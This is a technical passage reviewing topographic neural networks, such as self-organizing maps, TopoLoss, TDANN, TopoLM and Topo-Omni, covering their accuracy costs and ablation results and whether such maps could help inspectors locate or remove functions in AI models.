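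Rotated and mirrored maps are equally good, but a twisted map is worse because its parts do not fit together. *Global Collaboration through Local Interaction in Competitive Learning* (2019) reports that a variant of the algorithm produced maps that were twisted or folded onto themselves. Runs with carefully chosen starting weights ended with similar errors, while some random starts did worse. *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps* also lists twists and mirroring among the differences between runs, but describes the algorithm as "highly insensitive" to its initial values. Both can be true if the units cover the data about equally well in every run but end up in different places.

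A common remedy is to start with the units spread evenly along the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. *Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps* (2012) notes that this gives only one starting configuration, whereas random selection allows an enormous number. The resulting map is reproducible but can still have folds.

### Charts of a finished network

Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a map to AlexNet, a trained image classifier, without changing the classifier's weights. They wanted to know whether the layout of the human visual cortex could arise from a smooth map of ordinary visual features. The layer just before AlexNet's output has 4,096 units, so it represents each picture as 4,096 numbers. Doshi and Konkle ran 50,000 photographs through the network and used these numbers as the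 inputs to a map of 20 by 20 units. They started the map along the first two principal components and went through the photographs 100 times, while the neighbourhood shrank from a radius of 10.

One large zone of the finished map responded more strongly to animals and another to inanimate objects, and the map also separated large things from small ones. Face-selective and scene-selective units formed separate clusters. The most face-selective unit responded more strongly to every face in one test set than to any other picture in it. Maps fitted to an untrained AlexNet, or directly to the pixels, lacked the large zones for animals and for size, so this organization came from what the network had learned.

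Doshi and Konkle also tested distorted pictures that kept the texture and rough form of an animal or object but were no longer recognizable to people. These produced almost the same map of preferences for animals over objects as the original pictures (a correlation of 0.93). The "animal" zone therefore responds largely to textures and shapes that animals tend to have. An inspector could make a similar mistake by labelling a region "bioweapons" because it responded to texts on that subject, when it was actually responding to the laboratory jargon in them.

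Some categories, such as bodies, had no region of their own. Units that preferred bodies to most other things lay in the same place as the units for faces, and their preference for bodies became clear only when Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison. Two other teams had used related methods to map different layers of AlexNet and reported separate regions for bodies. Whether a category appears as a separate region can therefore depend on the layer, the mapping method and the test for selectivity.

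A fitted map charts a layer's activity but does not assign positions to the layer's own units, as sorting the neurons after training would. Each of the 400 map units is a new element that computes a weighted sum of all 4,096 AlexNet units. AlexNet does not use these sums, so deleting the map's entire face region would not change any of the classifier's answers. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) points out that a map added after training leaves the underlying representations unchanged. To act on the network, an inspector would have to translate a map region back into directions in the original layer, erase those directions and check what else the network could no longer do. Doshi and Konkle did not try this, and the map gives no reason to expect that the erasure would affect only the targeted ability.

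Still, a chart could help an inspector decide where to look. Making one doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, and anyone with access to the model's activations can do it. Doshi and Konkle also generated an artificial picture that strongly activates each map unit, starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels. The pictures changed gradually across the map from animal-like textures to scene-like ones. With this technique, an inspector can get an idea of what a region responds to without having to guess the right category first, as they would with the methods based on matched prompts.

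For monitoring, an overseer could record where each new input lands on the map and raise an alarm when it falls in a suspicious region. The distance between an input and its winner might also be informative, since a large distance means that the input resembles nothing in the data used to make the map. Neither use was tested in the work on AlexNet, and both would be harder for a dangerous ability that the model seldom uses, because it would get few map units or none. In the microphone simulations, making the learning step three times as large for sounds inside the circle had practically the same effect as making those sounds three times as frequent. An inspector who already had examples of a rare subject could enlarge it on the map in the same way.

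### Maps built into training

For a network's own units to have meaningful positions, the mapping has to happen while they learn. *Classifier with Hierarchical Topographical Maps as Internal Representation* (2014) combined Kohonen's rule with ordinary error correction in a simple classifier. The error signal drew items with the same label together on the map and pushed items with different labels apart. Deep networks are harder to train this way because every layer must supply useful features to the next while Kohonen's rule pulls its weights in other directions.

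Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, studied the problem in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They placed the filters of each layer on a grid. At every training step they updated all the weights by gradient descent, chose a winning filter $c$ in each layer, and then pulled the other filters towards it:

$$w_j^{\text{new}}=w_j+\alpha\,h_{jc}\,(w_c-w_j)$$

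Kohonen's rule moves units towards the input, whereas this method moves them towards the winner's weights and leaves the winner where gradient descent put it. In a layer with 64 filters on an 8 by 8 grid, the neighbourhood's initial width was 8, so at first each winner affected nearly the whole layer.

The two versions differ in how they choose the winner. The activation-based version follows Kohonen in picking the filter with the strongest average response. Suppose filter A responds strongly to blue areas, which are common in photographs but say little about what the objects are, while filter B responds weakly to a kind of edge that helps tell a cup from a bowl. Filter A wins, and its neighbours become more like it. In the actual network, most filters in the first layer came to detect coloured blobs, and a small group of filters kept winning.

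The credit-based version picks the filter whose weights have the largest gradient for the classification error. In the example, that would probably be filter B. Most filters in the first layer became edge detectors of various orientations and sizes. Dehghani and colleagues measured the error just before and after each map update to see whether the map was interfering with the task. Activation-based updates consistently raised the error, while credit-based updates did much less harm.

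Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of pictures, fell by 11% with credit-based maps and by 27% with activation-based ones, compared with an ordinary ResNet-18. Dehghani and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. If the ordinary network scored 70%, the credit-based one would score 59% in the first case and 62% in the second. *Credit-based self-organization yields cortex-like topography in deep convolutional networks* (Dehghani and Bashivan, 2023), an earlier conference abstract, gave reductions of about 17–27% for several variants.

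Dehghani and colleagues also report a 26% drop for TDANN, a network that gets its topography from a spatial loss. That comparison is less fair because TDANN learned without labels, which by itself can lower its score on a labelled test. Deb and colleagues found a drop of only 6% when they compared TDANN with its own non-topographic baseline. The comparison between the two kinds of self-organizing map is more reliable because they shared architecture, data and settings. It supports the idea that the choice of winner caused much of the drop.

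Some of the remaining loss in performance may be inherent in the method. A filter that nearly duplicates its neighbour adds little information, so a layer of similar filters can distinguish fewer things than an equally large layer of distinct filters. The rule also does not guarantee that training will settle into a stable map, although Dehghani and colleagues saw stable training in all their experiments.

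The network's own filters are arranged by what they respond to. In the deeper layers of the credit-based network, filters selective for faces, bodies and places formed clusters, with smoother transitions between them than in the activation-based network. An inspector could read the activity of such a cluster directly, or ablate it. Running the finished network takes no extra computation, because winners are chosen only during training. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that targeting clusters linked to undesired outputs could help reduce harmful behaviour, but they did not ablate any clusters, so it is unknown how ablating one would affect other categories.

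Only the developer can build in such a map, and they must give up some accuracy before anyone knows whether the clusters will be useful. Retraining from different starting weights could also move the clusters, so an inspector would need to locate each function again in every new model. Kohonen's seeds might keep a function in the same part of the sheet across models, but Dehghani and colleagues did not use them.

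## Losses that place similar units next to each other

Dehghani and colleagues updated their network's weights twice at every training step, once to reduce its errors and once to pull neighbouring filters together, and the second update could undo part of the first. A spatial loss puts both aims into the single quantity that gradient descent minimizes:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{spatial}}$$

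Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors, $L_{\text{spatial}}$ is small when neighbouring units are similar, and $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and a smoother map. Each unit's position stays fixed during training, as in Kohonen's maps. Some researchers calculate the spatial term from the units' responses and others from their weights. Another approach restricts which units can connect. These choices affect how much performance the network loses and how easily it can reach a low spatial loss without forming a useful map.

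### Matching correlation to distance

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, built the Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Network (TDANN) to explain why the visual cortex has maps. They took the image classifier ResNet-18 and gave every unit in its convolutional layers a place on a simulated sheet of cortex, so that units looking at nearby parts of the image start out near each other. The spatial loss then encourages nearby units to have more strongly correlated responses than distant ones. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the same principle to a language model. Their loss for one layer is

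$$SL=\tfrac12\bigl(1-\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf r,\mathbf d)\bigr)$$

The list $\mathbf r$ contains the correlation between each pair of units' responses to the current batch of text, and the list $\mathbf d$ contains the inverse distance for the same pairs. The loss is near 0 when the most strongly correlated pairs are also the closest, so that the two lists rise and fall together, and near 1 when the most strongly correlated pairs are the farthest apart.

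Suppose a layer has three units, A, B and C. The responses of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, those of B and C 0.6, and those of A and C 0.1. The units sit on a line, one step apart.

| Order on the line | Inverse distances (AB, BC, AC) | corr(r, d) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| B-A-C | 1, 0.5, 1 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| A-C-B | 0.5, 1, 1 | −0.72 | 0.86 |

Training with a spatial loss can't move similar units together, because each unit's position is fixed. If units A and B respond alike but the units sit in the order A-C-B, gradient descent has to change their weights until A and C respond more alike and A and B less alike. A self-organizing chart could instead reorder the units as A-B-C.

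The loss depends only on the pattern of correlations, not their size. With correlations of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.01, the order A-B-C would still give a loss of 0.02. A low loss therefore means that similarity falls off with distance in the right way, but neighbours may still differ a great deal.

TopoLM is a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 blocks. Rathi and colleagues arranged the 784 outputs of each attention and feed-forward layer on a 28 by 28 grid. Each layer therefore has 306,936 pairs of units, so at each step they calculated the loss for only five randomly chosen neighbourhoods of at most 11 by 11 units, or at most 7,260 pairs each. They set $\alpha$ to 2.5 after an extensive search, because lower values produced too little topography and higher ones harmed the model's performance. Margalit and colleagues chose their value, 0.25, by comparing the network with measurements from primate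 and human brains. Neither team was trying to make a network easy to inspect, so the best setting for that purpose could be quite different.

Rathi and colleagues tested whether TopoLM had meaningful regions by presenting it with verbs and nouns and mapping which units preferred which. They measured clustering with Moran's $I$, a statistic that is about 0 when neighbouring values are unrelated and close to 1 when they are nearly the same. It was 0.48 for TopoLM and 0.11 for a model trained without the spatial loss. When they blurred the activations to imitate a brain scanner, which averages over many neurons, the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.60. The unblurred figures are the relevant ones for someone who can read every unit directly.

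The regions also depended on the words used to find them. Moran's $I$ was 0.80 for concrete verbs and nouns such as "knit" and "goose", but 0.23 for abstract ones such as "heal" and "clue". This difference matches findings in the human brain, which was the point of the experiment. But an inspector who probed the model only with abstract words might have concluded that it had no verb region.

TDANN's map of preferred line angles was much smoother than that of the same network trained without the spatial loss, but fewer of its units had a clear preference. Margalit and colleagues measured how many units in an early layer respond strongly to lines at one angle and weakly to others. Across training runs, 20–31% of TDANN's units did so, compared with 35–50% without the spatial loss.

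### Comparing the weights with a blurred copy

Deb and colleagues calculate their spatial term, TopoLoss, from the weights alone. A layer with $o$ units and $i$ inputs has a table of $o\times i$ weights. They arrange the units on a sheet that is as close to square as possible and stack the weights behind it, so that each of the $i$ slices of the stack is a map of how strongly one input feeds each unit. They then blur every slice by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and stretching it back to full size. The loss compares each slice $C_i$ with its blurred copy $C'_i$:

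$$L_{\text{topo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C'_i}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C'_i\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. A smooth slice gives a cosine near 1 because blurring hardly changes it, whereas blurring removes most of a jagged slice.

A simplified example has four units in a row and a blur that replaces each pair of weights with its average. If the weights are 3, 1, −1 and −3, the blurred copy is 2, 2, −2, −2, and the cosine between the weights and the copy is 0.89. If the order is 3, −1, 1, −3, the copy is 1, 1, −1, −1 and the cosine is only 0.45. Training favours the smoother order because a higher cosine lowers the total loss.

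Units with similar weights usually respond alike, because all the units in a layer receive the same inputs. TopoLoss can therefore produce maps of activity without calculating correlations between responses. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of 1–2% and applied the method to convolutional networks, a vision transformer and two kinds of language model. In the language models they applied it to the first layer of each feed-forward block, since earlier research suggests that these blocks store much of a model's knowledge about the world. That choice is also sensible for oversight that aims to find and remove knowledge, though it leaves the attention layers without a map.

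### Restricting the connections

*Topoformer* has no spatial loss. Binhuraib and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that position affects the calculation. In ordinary attention, each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the model decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. With four entries, the score is

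$$q_1k_1+q_2k_2+q_3k_3+q_4k_4$$

Anyone could reorder the entries in both lists without changing the score, which is permutation symmetry again. In spatial querying, each key entry is multiplied by the sum of a local pool of query entries. If the pool reaches one step to either side, the score becomes

$$(q_1+q_2)k_1+(q_1+q_2+q_3)k_2+(q_2+q_3+q_4)k_3+(q_3+q_4)k_4$$

The order of the entries now matters. The entry $q_2$ affects the score through $k_1+k_2+k_3$, and its neighbour $q_3$ affects it through $k_2+k_3+k_4$. These sums share two of their three terms, so training pushes the two entries in similar directions.

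Spatial querying organizes the queries and keys but not the information that attention passes on. To organize that information too, Binhuraib and colleagues added spatial reweighting, which lets each output of the attention layer draw only on a nearby patch of units. They had to initialize these local connections with large positive weights to get a clear map.

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) describes the all-topographic neural network (All-TNN), in which every unit has its own weights and receives input from a small part of the layer below. A smoothness loss on the weights makes those of neighbouring units similar. An ordinary convolutional network instead applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a filter's preference can't vary from place to place.

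When Lu and colleagues kept All-TNN's local connections but dropped the smoothness loss, units with different preferences were intermixed. *Topoformer* restricts connections differently, which may explain its different results. In All-TNN, several neighbouring units receive input from exactly the same patch of the layer below, so their inputs don't favour any particular order. In *Topoformer*, each entry has a slightly different pool from its neighbour. Local connections alone may therefore be enough to produce a map in some designs but not in others.

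The All-TNN maps depended on the training data as well as on the loss. Units in the centre of each layer had more varied preferences than those near the edge, because photographs usually have their subject in the middle. When Lu and colleagues shifted every training image 30 pixels towards the bottom right, the varied region moved in the same direction.

### What the constraint costs

The table compares each network with a control that differs only in the spatial constraint.

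| Network and test | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TDANN, object recognition | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| All-TNN ($\alpha=10$), object recognition | 36.9% | 36.0% |
| TopoLM, validation loss (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| TopoLM, BLiMP | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM, GLUE | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| *Topoformer*, GLUE | 76.9 | 75.3 |

BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and researchers fine-tune the model on them before testing it.

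TopoLM is clearly worse than the non-topographic model at predicting text, which is what it was trained to do. Its validation loss is 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the other model. Because the scale is logarithmic, this small difference means that TopoLM is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 21.7 equally likely tokens, rather than about 19.4. Its better result on GLUE is harder to interpret. Rathi and colleagues kept the spatial loss during fine-tuning and suggest that it reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental details of a small training set. They trained one model of each kind, so some of the differences on these benchmarks may also come from chance.

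The table understates the loss in performance for *Topoformer* and All-TNN, because their controls already performed worse than standard models. *Topoformer* and its control use a single attention head, whereas transformers normally split attention into several heads that work in parallel. An ordinary multi-head model scored 78.1 on GLUE, 2.8 points more than *Topoformer*, and the single head accounted for 1.2 of those points. In a smaller test with a one-layer model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 83% without spatial constraints, 81% with spatial querying and 75% with both spatial querying and spatial reweighting. For All-TNN, giving every unit its own weights reduced accuracy far more than smoothing those weights did. A standard convolutional network scored 43.2%, about six points more than the control in the table.

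Deb and colleagues wanted to show that a network can be made topographic with little loss of accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 with TopoLoss in the same eight places where TDANN has its spatial loss, and compared each network with its own non-topographic baseline. Accuracy fell by 3% with TopoLoss, compared with the 6% mentioned earlier for TDANN. The appendix to their paper gives 5% for TDANN, close to the 4.6 percentage points that Margalit and colleagues measured. The two networks had the same architecture and had maps in the same places, but only TDANN learned without labels. TopoLoss probably does reduce accuracy less than TDANN's spatial loss, though one pair of figures isn't enough to tell how much less.

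Accuracy falls further as the map covers more of the network and is enforced more strongly. When Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to all the convolutional layers in the network's main blocks, accuracy fell by 7%, and at the strongest setting they tried it fell by 25%. ResNet-50 with a weak version of TopoLoss did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18, which is a smaller network, so a developer would be training and running the larger model for the accuracy of the smaller one.

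The language results are more encouraging. Deb and colleagues trained two kinds of model with about 125 million parameters, one on Wikipedia and one on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The first kind matched its baseline on BLiMP. The second came close, and its gap to the baseline didn't grow as the training text increased from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. But the models in which Han and colleagues searched for dedicated neurons are roughly 200 to 1,000 times larger. Deb and colleagues list scaling up TopoLoss as future work and expect no difficulty in doing so.

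A stronger constraint does not necessarily give an inspector a more precise map. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through weight similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) trained small image classifiers with six strengths of a loss on neighbouring weights and measured the average grid distance between units that respond alike. In the classifiers for handwritten digits, this distance was shortest at moderate strengths and grew again at higher ones, because increasingly large areas responded in the same way. Lu and colleagues likewise found bigger clusters as they strengthened the smoothness loss. A region that covers much of the sheet is easy to find but less useful for removing one function while sparing the rest.

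### Fewer dimensions and more duplicates

Effective dimensionality measures how much variety remains in a layer when neighbouring units become alike:

$$ED=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the layer's activity along one principal component. Four unrelated units that vary equally have $\lambda=(1,1,1,1)$, which gives $16/4=4$. If the units instead form two pairs of exact duplicates, $\lambda=(2,2,0,0)$ and the result is $16/8=2$.

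Deb and colleagues found that smoother networks had lower effective dimensionality, with a correlation of −0.85 across their vision models and −0.96 across their language models. Dimensionality did not correlate significantly with accuracy in either group, which is some evidence that smoother networks did not have fewer dimensions merely because they were less accurate. However, all these correlations come from only a handful of models. In one family of language models, dimensionality rose slightly when Deb and colleagues added a little topography, then fell as they added more. Truong and Hasson found the same rise in their classifiers at the weakest setting.

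With fewer dimensions, an inspector has fewer directions to examine, but the network has less room to represent functions separately, which may encourage superposition. It is an open question which effect matters more for oversight.

The duplication makes topographic networks tolerant of damage. Deb and colleagues pruned their models by setting the smallest weights to zero, and the topographic models lost less performance than ordinary ones, for both images and text. They also shrank the sheets by keeping one set of weights for several neighbouring units. Cutting a language model's topographic layers by 80% reduced its total parameters from 125.6 million to 102.3 million, and the strongly topographic versions kept most of their performance. This method failed completely on convolutional networks. In Truong and Hasson's classifiers, random noise in the weights between the map and the output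 also did less harm when neighbouring units had similar weights.

To test where on the map the duplicates are, Lu and colleagues switched off a quarter of the units, either in areas where neighbours had varied preferences or in areas where they were nearly uniform. At a moderate strength of the smoothness loss, accuracy fell from 36% to 10% when the damage was in varied areas and to 29% when it was in uniform ones. In the control without that loss, damage to the relatively uniform areas did more harm. The smoothness of an All-TNN map is therefore a fair guide to which units the network can do without.

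Tolerance of damage helps with compressing a model but makes removing a function from it harder. If a unit's eight neighbours can do nearly the same job, ablating that unit alone will make it look unimportant, so the inspector has to ablate the whole patch. A fair control would be to ablate other patches of the same size and shape, because scattered random units all have intact neighbours that can compensate for their loss.

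### A low loss without the intended map

Gradient descent finds whatever arrangement of weights lowers the loss most easily, which is not always a topographic map. When Rathi and colleagues gave every layer of TopoLM the same layout, the network formed one spatial pattern and repeated it from layer to layer instead of organizing each layer separately. They prevented this by shuffling the units' positions differently for each layer, so that a pattern that is smooth in one layer looks scrambled in the next.

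Rathi and colleagues wanted distinct maps because the brain's hierarchy is unlike that of a language model. An overseer might prefer the repeated pattern, since a function would then appear in the same place throughout the network. But a cluster in a late layer could be just a copy of one in an early layer, and the overseer would then learn little from it about what the late layer does. With the shuffling, TopoLM has 24 unrelated maps, two for each block, so an overseer following one function through the model would have to find it on each map.

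Networks can also reduce a loss on weights by shrinking the weights. In *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, Sander and Hasson (2026) penalized the distance between the weights of neighbouring units in image classifiers. Suppose two neighbours have the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3). They respond to entirely different inputs, and the distance between their weights is 4.24. Dividing all the weights by ten reduces the distance to 0.42, but the units still respond to different inputs, and the next layer can make up for the change by multiplying their outputs by ten. Sander and Hasson found that, under strong penalties, their networks shrank the weights in this way instead of aligning the weights of neighbours.

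Shrinking all the weights together can't lower TopoLoss, because it leaves the cosine in the formula unchanged, but it does lower a penalty on squared differences. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, which tests by ablation whether topographic clusters matter to a network's answers, uses such a penalty under the name TopoLoss. Anyone who relies on a low spatial loss as evidence of a map should therefore check which formula produced it and whether the weights have shrunk.

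A loss on responses that compares only immediate neighbours can reward duplicate units as much as smooth variation. Truong and Hasson tried one that averages $1-r$ over each unit's neighbours, where $r$ is the correlation between their responses. For a unit with eight neighbours, the average is 0.75 whether all eight have a correlation of 0.25 with it or two are perfect duplicates and six are uncorrelated. The networks produced near-duplicates, and at the strongest setting about 21% of all pairs of units were almost perfectly correlated. Neighbouring activity alternated between high and low instead of changing smoothly, and in the digit classifiers, units that responded alike were about as far apart as in an ordinary network with randomly assigned positions.

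The loss used in TDANN and TopoLM is harder to satisfy this way because it also depends on how similarity falls off with distance. When Truong and Hasson tried a version that compares all pairs of units, the resulting maps were very different from those produced by the purely local version.

Training details that seem unrelated to topography can also affect whether smooth maps form. Sander and Hasson obtained them only with dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training. Without it, few units were active at a time. Dropout probably helps because a network that relies on a single unit does worse when that unit is switched off, so training spreads each function over several units.

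A map that scores well for smoothness may contain very little information. When Rathi and colleagues tested *Topoformer* with verbs and nouns, Moran's $I$ was 0.66, higher than for TopoLM, but only about 11% of the units had a statistically significant preference. With a second set of words, Moran's $I$ was about 0.60 and no unit had a significant preference. Slight, meaningless differences can form smooth patches if neighbouring units share most of their connections. The comparison is unfair to *Topoformer* in some respects, since its training text was much smaller and its maps lie only in the attention layers, but it shows why researchers need to test what the units in a smooth map respond to.

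### A different map in each training run

An inspector's map of one model may not apply to the next. Sander and Hasson compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The stronger the topographic constraint, the less consistent the representations were across networks, although accuracy remained high when training used labels. They conclude that there are several comparably good topographic solutions and that which one a network reaches depends on chance. The networks were small and the pictures came from only ten categories, but none of the losses described here favours one location for a function over another.

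Brains vary in a similar way. *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies* (2025) attributes part of the difference between people's maps in association cortex, the regions beyond the basic senses, to different layouts of shared representations. If artificial networks differed only in layout, an inspector could match a new model's regions to an old one's by comparing their responses to the same inputs. The drop in consistency suggests this may not always work. But Sander and Hasson found that combining the predictions of dissimilar networks improved accuracy only slightly more than combining those of ordinary ones. Networks that had learned very different things should have corrected more of each other's mistakes, so the runs may differ more in how they encode information than in what they can do.

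Maps seem to settle early within a single training run. In All-TNN, the broad layout appeared in the first passes through the training data, and later training mostly refined it. This would help an overseer who wants to start mapping before training ends. But Lu and colleagues used the same set of pictures throughout, and a later stage with new material, such as the training that turns a language model into an assistant, could change the layout more.

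Deb and colleagues fine-tuned some of their language models on Shakespeare and on computer code with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. They put the additions only in the attention layers, so the weights that form the map did not change. The models learned the new material at least as well as ordinary ones. But the inputs to the mapped units changed, and a unit with the same weights can take on a different role when its inputs carry different information. They measured how well the models predicted the new text but did not check whether each region kept its role.

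Redrawing a map takes little computation once suitable examples are available. Rathi and colleagues located the language-selective units of TopoLM by running 160 sentences and 160 strings of nonsense words through it. Getting suitable examples for a given function, such as the matched prompts of Han and colleagues, is harder. A monitor or safety rule that refers to a fixed block of units would also need to be rechecked for every new model, and probably after every substantial round of training.

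## Stimulating and removing regions of topographic networks

A cluster of units that responds to faces may contribute little to recognizing them. Its units could be detecting skin tones that later layers ignore, or other groups could be making the same contribution. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted units from image classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss had little relation to how clearly the deleted units preferred one class of picture. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered to most classes, others only to particular classes, and some not at all.

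A region's label is a guess until someone stimulates or removes the region. Lu and colleagues switched off parts of their maps, but chose those parts by how varied the units were, not by what the units did. Two experiments from 2026 selected units by function, one in a model that handles images, sound and text, and the other in a small image classifier.

### Putting a finished model on a sheet

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* introduced Topo-Omni in June 2026. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that accepts images, audio and text. That model has a 32-layer vision encoder, a 32-layer audio encoder, and a 36-layer language module that combines their outputs and produces the answer.

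After every layer, they inserted a square matrix $W$ that turns the layer's activations $h$ into activity $s$ on a sheet, followed by a second matrix that turns the sheet's activity back into ordinary activations:

$$s=Wh,\qquad h=W^{+}s$$

If $W$ is invertible, the matrix $W^{+}$ undoes it exactly. Training starts with $W$ almost equal to the identity matrix, so each unit on the sheet begins as a near copy of one of the layer's coordinates.

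Suppose a layer has two coordinates with the values 2 and 1, and $W$ replaces them with their sum and their difference. The sheet units then have the values 3 and 1, and $W^{+}$ restores 2 and 1, so the model computes what it did before. But if an experimenter sets the second sheet unit to zero, $W^{+}$ returns 1.5 and 1.5, and both original coordinates change. A unit on this sheet is a direction in the layer's activity, similar to the directions that Saha and colleagues used to separate functions that share neurons.

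TopoLM has a separate sheet for each layer, whereas Topo-Omni has one sheet for the whole model. AlKhamissi and colleagues joined the sheets of successive layers, put vision and audio side by side, and placed the language module on top. They then fine-tuned the model with the same kind of spatial loss as TopoLM, calculated on 100 random neighbourhoods at a time. A neighbourhood can span two layers or the border between vision and language.

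The task loss used 4,364 videos with captions written by the original Qwen model, so it trained Topo-Omni to behave like the original. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy on the same data without the spatial loss. They compared all three models on OmniBench, whose questions require a model to interpret an image, a sound and a text together.

| OmniBench accuracy | Topo-Omni | Control without the spatial loss | Original model |
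|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 43.78% | 43.70% | 43.35% |
| Music | 52.83% | 53.77% | 52.83% |
| Speech | 43.58% | 43.84% | 43.06% |
| Sound events | 40.75% | 39.25% | 40.38% |

None of Topo-Omni's differences from the other two models is statistically significant, whereas most networks that learned their maps from scratch lost accuracy. The design probably helps, because $W$ can rearrange the sheet without changing the model's answers. However, OmniBench doesn't measure programming, mathematics or long written answers, and the fine-tuning was brief. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open how the spatial loss would behave with much more training data.

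### How strongly the regions prefer their category

To find the regions, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed tests from brain imaging. Each test compares two kinds of input and picks out the units that respond more to one of them. They express the strength of the preference as $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"), which is conventionally the difference between two average responses divided by their typical spread:

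$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{preferred}}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma}$$

If a region's response averages 12 for sentences and 10 for nonsense words, and responses to each typically vary by 2 around their average, $d'$ is 1. One can also convert $d'$ into the chance that a random response to the preferred input is stronger than a random response to the other, which is 50% for a region with no preference. The percentages in the table assume bell-shaped distributions with equal spread.

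| Region | Comparison | $d'$ | Chance that the preferred input gives the stronger response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Sentences and lists of non-words | 1.39 | 84% |
| Demanding reasoning | Arithmetic and questions about stories | 0.54 | 65% |
| Faces | Faces and all other categories | 0.36 | 60% |
| Scenes | Scenes and all other categories | 0.21 | 56% |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% |

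Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes. The test compares questions about a person's false belief with questions about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. Both require reasoning about outdated information, but only the false belief involves a mind. On average, the 598 units in the region had a tiny but highly statistically significant preference for false beliefs. No unit on the whole sheet passed the strict threshold the researchers used for other regions, so they relaxed it for this one.

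Part of the gap between 1.39 and 0.15 comes from the tests. Sentences and non-words differ in almost every respect, while the two kinds of question in the theory-of-mind test are similar by design. An overseer would often face the harder task of distinguishing similar cases, such as a model explaining how a toxin works and one explaining how to use it.

The control had a similar number of selective units, with similarly strong preferences, so the spatial loss did not create these preferences. But the control's selective units were scattered across its sheet. Topo-Omni's clusters were much tighter than the control's for pictures and sounds, but only somewhat tighter for language, arithmetic and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues think this is because the sheet was trained on video and sound, whereas the tests of language and reasoning used text. If they are right, a good map of what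 a model has learned from text will have to be trained on text.

### Driving and suppressing the face region

To change what the model perceives, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the average activity of the chosen units for faces and subtracted their average for everything else. This gives a vector $v$, which they added to the units' activity $a$ while the model was running:

$$a_{\text{new}}=a+\lambda v$$

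A positive $\lambda$ stimulates the region, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses it. If a unit averages 5 for faces and 3 for other things, its entry in $v$ is the difference, 2. Setting $\lambda=1$ raises the unit's typical response to a house from 3 to 5, the usual value for a face, and setting $\lambda=-1$ lowers its typical response to a face from 5 to 3.

Stimulating 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Stimulating the regions for bodies, scenes or objects had a similar but much weaker effect. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder nearly eliminated face identification but left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects about the same. Suppressing the regions for those other categories reduced face identification only modestly.

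These are strong results for a region whose $d'$ is only 0.36. The body region showed the opposite pattern. It responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies, yet suppressing it left face identification almost intact. Anyone who judged the two regions by their responses alone would overestimate how much the body region matters to recognizing faces.

The evidence does not establish a double dissociation, because the results for suppressing the other regions cover only face identification. A double dissociation would also require, for example, that suppressing the scene region impair scene recognition.

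Suppression in this experiment is also more forceful than switching units off, because it pushes them towards the pattern that means "no face", much like the swapped-in values Han and colleagues used. Those values did far more damage than setting the same neurons to zero, so zeroing Topo-Omni's face units might leave more of the ability intact.

It is also unclear how much the map contributed. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the units by ranking them on selectivity, and they could have done the same with the scattered units of the control. They acknowledge that such interventions are possible without topography, but they did not drive or suppress units in the control, so nobody knows whether Topo-Omni's face units are any easier to suppress cleanly.

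Ordinary language models can also lose one ability and keep others. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes switching off selected attention heads to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. This produced the intended kind of impairment in 38 of 42 settings and scrambled the model's output in the other four. With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B-chat could tell only fragments of the story of Cinderella, though it still answered that it knew the story. These models had no topographic map, so a map is worth having only if it makes the right units easier to find or lets researchers remove one ability with less damage to others.

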